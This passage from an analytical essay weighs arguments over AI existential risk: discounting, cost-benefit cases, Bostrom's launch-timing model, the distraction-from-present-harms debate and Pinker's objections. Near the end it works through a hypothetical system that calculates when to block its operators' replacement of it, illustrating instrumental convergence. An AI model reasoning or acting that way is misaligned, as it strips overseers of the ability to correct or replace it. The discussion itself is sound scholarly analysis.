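The last column shows why discounting is so damaging to the longtermist argument. If the population stayed at its present size for ever, a 3 per cent annual discount rate would make all future life count for only as much as about 33 years of life for today's population. The total would be large only if the population grew at nearly the discount rate.

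These are realistic rates. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses 2 and 3 per cent, while the White House office that reviews regulations asks for 3 and 7. One reason for discounting is opportunity cost, since money that a government doesn't spend today can earn a return and buy more protection later. The other is that people prefer good things sooner. That preference may be a fair guide for decisions about one's own life, but it is harder to defend for decisions about other people's lives. At 3 per cent, one death today counts for as much as 19 deaths a century from now, even if all 20 people would suffer equally.

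Even a critic who discounts at these rates can't ignore a catastrophe a century away. The deaths of eight billion people in 100 years would count for as much as about 400 million deaths today at 3 per cent, and about nine million at 7 per cent. Caring about those eight billion doesn't require longtermism, because they would be alive when the catastrophe happened, unlike people who never came to exist. Most people who want nuclear waste buried safely already care about such future people. If the danger is ten years away, discounting at 3 per cent reduces its weight by only about a quarter.

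### Counting only people now alive

Even if future people count for nothing, a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide from all causes in 15 months. This figure is an average of two outcomes, a 99 per cent chance of no such catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance that everybody dies, and it makes the risk comparable with more familiar ones. It also assumes that the catastrophe comes soon, because many of the people alive today will have died of something else by 2070.

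In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that advocates should stop leading with longtermism. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Given that forecast, he wrote, anyone under about 50 should worry that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought advocates should say this to people who aren't philosophers, because objections would then focus on whether there really is a high chance of everyone dying soon, rather than on what people owe to the inhabitants of the year 30,000.

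Shulman and Thornley use the same idea to argue for public spending. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

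In its simplest form, the calculation for AI assumes a catastrophe that would kill all 335 million Americans. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 335,000 lives on average, worth about $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life. Shulman and Thornley are more cautious. They consider a programme to reduce the danger from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war over a decade, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population of fewer than nine billion.

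| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| US population | 330 million |
| An American's chance of dying if there is a catastrophe | at least 5/9 |
| Reduction in the risk of a catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% | $646 billion |
| Part of that value that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |
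| Cost of the programme | under $400 billion |

So the programme is worth its cost even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main value for a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or more than 20 times the cost.

The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe that decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they haven't measured it, and whether it is plausible depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Relying largely on Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk from all three sources at about 1.85 per cent for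 the decade, so the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of it. A critic who puts the combined risk at 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, can't accept a reduction of 1 in 1,000, because that is more than the whole risk.

The calculation also includes little spending on AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, while most is for preventing pandemics. They can defend the pandemic spending without forecasting anything unprecedented, since pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century. AI has no such record, but at the prices in the table, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

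A critic who would rather spend the money on global poverty can set a harder test, which is whether AI safety spending does as much good for people now alive as the best charities would. Alexander estimates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which those charities could save for about $30 million. At that rate, $10 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 3,000. It might well do so, but nobody has shown that it would, and some safety work may increase the danger. RLHF, for example, came out of safety research and helped turn language models into successful products.

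### When the case does depend on future people

If a risk is small enough, the benefit to living people no longer justifies spending heavily to reduce it. In a 2013 paper Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The same reduction would save, on average, 80 of the eight billion people now alive, which is worth doing if it is cheap. Bostrom's figure is more than a million times larger, and virtually all of the difference comes from people who don't yet exist.

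Shulman and Thornley think this kind of reasoning "overshoots" as a guide for governments, because it could justify almost any sacrifice by living people for a minute reduction in risk. A government that accepted it might pay researchers large salaries not to develop technologies that are only very slightly dangerous, or cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose permanently isolated residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists in politics to ask only for what passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens choose to fund for the sake of the future. They think that if each American were willing to give $5 a year, the resulting $1.65 billion would be enough for extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could shelter and then rebuild.

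The two ways of counting can also lead to different choices when the risk is not small. Alexander gives the example of choosing between rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain and preventing a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only living people should be indifferent, while a longtermist should strongly prefer to prevent the war. Alexander doubts that real choices are often so close, and thinks that in practice thoughtful people with short and long horizons nearly always want the same things.

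MacAskill was less sure. He replied to Alexander that any such agreement was "a very fragile state of affairs" which new evidence or more money could easily change. If progress in AI slowed, people who had joined the cause out of fear for their own lives might lose interest. He also saw a problem with telling people who aren't longtermists how important AI could be. They might decide that the enormous benefits they would get from aligned AI outweighed the risk, and want to build it faster.

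### The case for going faster

Four years later, Bostrom himself published a version of that argument. In his 2026 paper, he sets aside possible future people and asks when superintelligence should arrive if only people now alive matter. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

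His simplest model assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, their risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it with a probability *x* of disaster therefore increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 per cent.

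Bostrom next considers a more realistic option than launching now or never, which is to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting makes a launch safer, but about 2.5 per cent of people die that year before they can benefit, and the best time to launch is when these two effects balance. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best time to launch by Bostrom's formula is after a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Discounting at 3 per cent a year adds about two years to the wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries that people stand to gain. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait instead, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

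Bostrom's more elaborate models divide the wait into the time before AGI exists and a possible pause between building it and deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan is therefore often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier.

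Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, and in a note posted with the paper he admits that the companion analysis from their point of view "might never get done". In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) complains that this lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion as a mere calculation when the other half of the analysis may never be written. He also thinks the model misrepresents the people it is supposed to serve. In his view, most people would not accept a 95 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030, or 20 per cent, or even 1 per cent, for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

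Bostrom allows for some of this caution. He notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that might double their remaining years, and finds that including such risk aversion lengthens the best delay but doesn't change his overall results. But adding up years of life can't show whether a company may take the gamble on behalf of people who have refused it.

Ignoring future people therefore weakens the case for a very long delay much more than it weakens the case for safety research. If research cut the risk by a fifth each year instead of a tenth, the best launch date under Bostrom's basic formula would move from about nine years away to seven, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 10.

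## The argument that it distracts from present harms

The critics who replied to the 2023 pause letter objected to its longtermism and also thought it would draw attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Gebru and colleagues wrote, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They listed three harms that the letter did not address: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

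Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added two complaints that year. It argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete over it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that this image lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its closing lines, which call for "serious discussion about actual risks" in place of "fearmongering narratives".

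Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that concentrating on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, made the same argument. The Independent reported during the UK government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that he worried "proximate challenges", such as AI's role in the 2024 elections, might be "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions".

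Richards and colleagues explain, as none of these remarks does, how worrying about one danger could stop people from dealing with another. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders can't support everything. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same risk. Sometimes the remedies conflict. A rule against releasing AI models openly might make a rogue system less likely, but could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. Richards and his co-authors object to making existential risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement proposed, but they don't want research on it to stop.

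### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues turned the popular version of the argument into two premises.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
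2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms that AI causes today.

They find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and campaigns on long-term AI risk. Clegg's employer, which builds AI, had an opposing interest. These interests are reasons to look closely at the evidence for each effect.

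Investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. Swoboda and his co-authors think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the increase in worry about extinction. That is plausible, since investors could see a product that people were using. But talk of all-powerful machines might also have added to the investment, and they have no measurement that rules this out.

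Executives are also prominent in the policy debate, though academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement too. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down the dangers. This suggests technology executives owe their influence to money and position. Their lobbying for self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but they would probably lobby anyway.

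There is less evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it, but it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists talk about in private. A better argument against the claim is that frightening legislators about the future would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

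Politicians' records are mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. But California's legislators had spent time on the vetoed bill, and the UK government emphasised existential risk at Bletchley Park. Swoboda and his co-authors reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss.

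Even if all four effects were real, they would distract from present harms only if attention to one danger reduced attention to another. It might instead draw attention to other dangers, since anyone asking how AI could cause a catastrophe has to consider many kinds of failure. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic text from training data, for example, helps with present harms but may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

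However, their reconstruction misses the simplest version of the argument, in which Richards and his co-authors rely on the scarcity of attention, money and legislative time. If those are scarce enough, talk of extinction could draw them away from present harms without attracting investors or helping executives.

### What people think after reading about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments on separate groups totaling 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

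Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

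Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
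|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the first study, the headlines slightly increased that concern.

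The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few results are likely to look significant by chance. After correction, the P value for this result was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third study did not reproduce the fall, but the two studies differed slightly, because participants in the second rated one statement of each kind and those in the third rated all of them. A small effect of this sort remains possible.

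People in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if existential harm means human extinction. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates a serious but ordinary harm at eight can rate extinction only two points higher.

A more important limitation is that participants can rate themselves very concerned about everything, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes after a single reading, not what years of such headlines do to budgets, laws or news coverage. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction: the result counts against the simple claim that individuals are distracted, but leaves open how institutions set agendas and spend money.

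Some safety advocates have read more into the experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

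### Attention, laws and money

Evidence from outside experiments is patchier. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to AI. The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They take catastrophic risk seriously themselves, so this finding was inconvenient for them.

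If warnings of extinction barely hold the public's attention, they can't be diverting much of it from other problems. Policymakers may be different, because they hear directly from executives and prominent scientists. In *AI Safety Summit*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained that the British government had backed a view that wealthy interests already represented, when it could have acted as a counterweight. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, however, the House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

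Organisations that work on present harms kept receiving money after the warnings became prominent. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but they don't show how much the same groups would have received if nobody had warned of extinction.

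AlgorithmWatch also pointed to a stark imbalance between the money available for advocacy on human rights and democracy and the money on the other side. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. But the imbalance doesn't show that this money was diverted from work on present harms. Donors who give to AI safety might otherwise have given to something unrelated to AI, such as preventing malaria, which was the loss that Pinker complained about. In that case, the warnings drew money away from those other causes, not from work to help people harmed by biased software.

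### What AI researchers worry about most

Asking researchers about their own priorities is another way to check whether extinction has crowded out other concerns. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey and analysed 4,260 responses. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, about a year after the Center for AI Safety's statement.

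One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" 3,718 people answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, compared with 5.1 per cent for hype and 4.5 per cent for bias.

The 3.4 per cent is somewhat too low as a measure of concern about the risk argument. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified worries about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). One answer in the safety category was that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Even so, the five categories together come to at most 12 per cent, since the team could put one answer in several categories.

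These researchers clearly still had worries other than extinction. The result lends some support to the complaint in *Nature*, because a danger that so few researchers put first was getting a great deal of public attention. However, the question doesn't show how worried people were about anything except their first choice. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. Someone who believes that could easily name misinformation as the bigger worry, because it is already happening.

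Answers also varied with people's expectations of the technology. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent about hype, compared with 1 per cent and 10 per cent of those who disagreed. The survey had a response rate of 7.6 per cent. AI has advanced a great deal since the summer of 2024, so the proportions may be different now.

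O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from a count of what researchers worry about.

### Whether present harms should come first

People who call existential risk a distraction usually mean two things, either of which can be true without the other. The first is a factual claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. The second is a claim about priority, that present harms matter more.

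Whether research on existential risk crowds out work on present harms does not settle whether the research deserves funding, which also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a government spends $100 million of new money on the research and cuts nothing else. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion, the government should still have spent the money on something else, perhaps on protecting people from biased or fraudulent AI. If the chance is one in ten, the government may be right to fund the research even with money taken from its work on bias.

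This is why Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, even on the most generous reading, leave much of the critics' case unanswered. So does a common reply from advocates, made in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), that the danger of a catastrophe is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Critics can agree that people can worry about both and still think one of the worries deserves very little money.

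Some critics argue directly that more immediate threats should take priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Richards and his co-authors reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They write that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They add that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. They compare AI with an asteroid strike, which could also end civilisation but which society spends little on preventing because it is so improbable.

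The comparison with asteroids is reasonable if a catastrophe caused by AI is similarly improbable, but advocates deny that it is. The point about urgency depends on timelines, which are much shorter now than they were in 2023. Neither argument can replace an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is and how much the work would reduce the risk. Even if critics are right that present harms should get most of the money, existential risk might still deserve more than it gets, and Richards and colleagues themselves want some of the research to continue.

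### Marcus on the effects of warning people

In his September 2026 article, Marcus concedes more to the advocates than most people who make this argument. He accepts that AI is already causing harm, that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, and that many people at the leading companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. In 2023 he urged society to pay attention to real dangers instead of far-fetched ones (Taipei Times, 2023). In the 2026 article he also argues that talk of extinction has made the real dangers worse.

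Marcus was responding to Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee who had warned that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus thinks a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is highly dangerous. Every time "Doomers" cry that AI will kill everyone, he writes, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He adds that the safety research they have sponsored has not produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. Others found Coxon's warning merely unhelpful. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about it.

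Marcus's argument doesn't depend on attention being scarce. The warnings could do damage by enriching the companies even if people cared about bias and misinformation as much as ever, so Hoes and Gilardi's results don't count against him. But his claim about investors is the first of the four effects that Swoboda and colleagues examined, and it has the same weakness. Investors also had products and likely profits to attract them, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings added. Marcus could make a stronger case from the commercial success of RLHF, but that would be an objection to some of the research rather than to the warnings.

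If Marcus is right, advocates have good reason to campaign differently, perhaps by talking about jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. But a warning's effect on investors is not evidence about whether it is true. Marcus disputes the warning itself on separate grounds, arguing that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over the world, nobody has adequately explained how it would kill every human.

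## The argument that machine intelligence is limited and would not seek power

Marcus imagines a superintelligent machine that wants to take over the world, and asks how it would kill everybody. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker questions the scenario itself. He thinks that "superintelligence" is a muddled idea, which would mean that developers can't build what many safety advocates fear. He also thinks that being intelligent does not make a machine want power. If so, the machines developers do build may have no reason to resist correction.

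Pinker has argued along these lines for more than a decade. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes a 2015 answer in which Pinker complained that stories of AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He suggested that AI might as easily develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also uses this argument about dominance, but Pinker has developed it at greater length and defended it in public against advocates of taking AI risk seriously.

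### Pinker's case in 2018

Pinker set out the argument in a passage of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that Popular Science adapted as *We're told to fear robots*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals come from natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning comes with urges to dominate rivals and pile up resources. Engineers who design a machine needn't include those urges. They could build something like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, ingenious creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker compares the fear of a robot takeover to a fear that jets will swoop down and seize our cattle because they can outfly eagles.

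He also described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain, rather than a potion that animals have a little of, people have more of and future machines will have in unlimited amounts. A computer that can simulate the climate may be unable to charm a mate. He argued that knowledge of the world comes from proposing explanations and testing them, and that a faster processor can't replace the tests. He therefore thought it nonsensical to ask when AI would exceed human intelligence, and called AGI "barely coherent".

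Pinker has a separate answer to stories in which a machine has no goals of its own but follows an instruction too literally, such as flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He calls these stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its instructions mean.

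### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange about language models such as GPT-3. He asked whether ever larger versions could eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, while Aaronson was more impressed by its abilities.

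Pinker wanted a definition of intelligence based on mechanism, and suggested "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022), a collection of commentary on the debate, includes a reader's remark that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had said almost the same thing decades earlier. Pinker thought superintelligence, by contrast, was like a superpower. He argued that anyone can list what Superman does and would recognise him on sight, but that no physiology, even with larger doses of steroids, gives a body all those powers.

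This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that one technique must eventually yield every ability. However, people can compare performance without knowing of a common mechanism. Jets and eagles fly in different ways, but it still makes sense to say that a jet is faster and carries more. Calling a machine superintelligent is the same kind of comparison. The word is imprecise, and such a machine may be hard to build, but neither makes the idea meaningless. Carlsmith's version of the risk argument also doesn't depend on superintelligence.

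Pinker returned to the point in September 2026, in an open letter to Scott Alexander. He complained that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people and on to an omniscient machine. He wrote that any real intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can know only what observation and experiment reveal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will pass human beings. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no good reason to expect this to happen just before machines reached the human level.

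Alexander also had evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has defended. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and among species of primates and birds. In AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without being specifically trained for those tasks.

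The commentator Richard Hanania raised a doubt about this kind of evidence in an email exchange with Pinker. He suggested that people who have had to defend *g* against bad objections may have come to think of intelligence as a single scale that runs across species and on to machines. His warning is fair, because the correlations don't show that intelligence is one substance, or how far it can go. Good runners tend to be good jumpers too, and nobody infers that athletic ability has no upper limit. But the correlations do count against the view that intelligence is a set of separate gadgets, each of which engineers would have to build by hand. If one training method improves many abilities at once, AI could become better than people at a wide range of work even though no single ingredient explains it.

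In November, Pinker still held that intelligence was a mechanism and not an elixir, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice. Alexander's reply doesn't depend on intelligence being an elixir, so they could both be right about this.

### How much observation limits a machine

Pinker's point about observation is stronger than his point about definitions. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he added that a machine can learn about the world only as fast as events happen. For example, a machine studying how mice age would have to wait for the mice to age, however much thinking it did.

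If experiments that nobody can speed up take a fraction *s* of a research project's time, and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 10% | 5.3 times as fast | 9.9 times as fast |
| 1% | 9.2 times as fast | 91 times as fast |

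If experiments take up half the time in research, even a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people can at most double the pace. This is a serious objection to stories in which a machine masters biology in an afternoon. The objection is much weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check most of the work. A machine might also choose experiments better and so need fewer of them, or run many at once.

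Human scientists, generals and company directors are under the same restriction. To outdo them, a machine would have to learn more from the observations available to everyone, which doesn't require omniscience. Pinker's argument rules out a machine that knows everything, but some advocates worry about one that is merely much better than its opponents.

Pinker also borrowed an argument about self-improvement from the technologist Ramez Naam. An AI that designs a faster chip still needs somebody to manufacture it, in a plant that uses enormous amounts of energy and materials from around the world. This limits how fast AI can improve through better hardware. Better software doesn't need a new factory, so the objection applies less to the AI research that Lifland and colleagues forecast.

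### Pinker's predictions

Alexander thinks Pinker's record of predictions should count against Pinker's theory. He writes that, starting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker seemed to find it implausible with each new GPT model that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. The table also includes a statement from *Enlightenment Now*.

| Year | Pinker's statement | What happened |
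|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI programs "will surely get better", though he saw no sign of runaway self-improvement and knew of no project to build AGI | They did get better, and the leading AI companies now openly aim at AGI |
| 2019 | AI was "nowhere near" general intelligence and could handle only problems that needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning | Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow |
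| 2022 | By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome failures such as adding one trophy to two | GPT-4 could do such sums |
| 2023 | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | On METR's measure, the length of software task that AI can complete, improvement has been roughly exponential |

Alexander overstates his case a little. Pinker wrote in 2018 that the programs would surely get better, so he did not think improvement implausible. The 2023 remark was about the speed of improvement, and "exponentially" means little without a specified measure. Much of what Pinker wrote in 2019 was a reasonable description of the systems of the day.

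Pinker's remark about AGI projects was wrong when he made it. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Pinker mentions in the same passage, had published a survey in November 2017 that identified 45 of them. The guess about the trophies matters more for Pinker's theory. Pinker and Marcus took such blunders as a sign that the whole approach lacked something, while Alexander expected larger models of the same general kind to stop making them. This was a fair test between the two views, and larger models did stop making such blunders, as Alexander expected.

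GPT-6 can still be described as good at some problems and bad at others, as Pinker's theory implies, but so can any machine short of omniscience, including a dangerous one. The theory would be reassuring only if we could use it to predict which problems AI will keep failing at. When Pinker has named specific problems, he has tended to underestimate AI.

### Whether a designed system would want power

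The evolutionary argument is stronger. Pinker is right that intelligence does not imply a lust for domination, and most advocates agree. His statement that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" is close to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker infers that a very intelligent machine could be harmless, while Bostrom infers that it could have a goal that is terrible for people. Both inferences are correct, because the thesis is only about what is possible.

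Instrumental convergence, the advocates' usual reason to expect resistance, requires a goal and some foresight, but no such lust. Pinker's example of the dam can illustrate this. Suppose the operators intend to replace the system that controls the water level. The system predicts a 90 per cent chance of keeping the right level if it stays in charge, and 30 per cent if the new software takes over. It could try to block the replacement. If the attempt failed, the operators would remove the controls, and the chance would fall to 10 per cent.

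Let *q* be the probability that an attempt to block the replacement works. Making the attempt then gives the system a 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) chance of keeping the right level, which is better than 30 per cent whenever *q* is above 25 per cent. The system has no rivals to dominate. By Pinker's own definition it is simply being intelligent, because it has found a new means to its goal.

The same calculation shows why a weak system might behave well. If *q* were one in ten, the system would do better to let the operators go ahead, even though its goal would be the same. So although no AI of 2018 had "made a move toward taking over the lab", as Pinker put it, this was little evidence of how more capable systems would behave. Whether later models have misbehaved in tests is discussed under the argument about evidence.

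The result also depends on what else the system cares about. If it considered defying its operators worse than losing 60 percentage points of its chance of success, it would never defy them, however sure it was of winning, because 60 points is the most it could gain. Such a system would be something like a shmoo, or like Thorstad declining to rob a bank.

Pinker thinks developers will get shmoos because engineers design machines, whereas evolution produced us. But developers train a modern language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. This kind of training gave the coin-collecting agent a goal that nobody had chosen. Much of the text used to train language models also comes from humans, whose limbic systems Pinker describes. None of this proves that training produces a wish for power, and training differs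 from natural selection in important ways. But it does mean that the history of *Homo sapiens* isn't enough to determine what goals a trained system will have.

### Whether Pinker answers instrumental convergence

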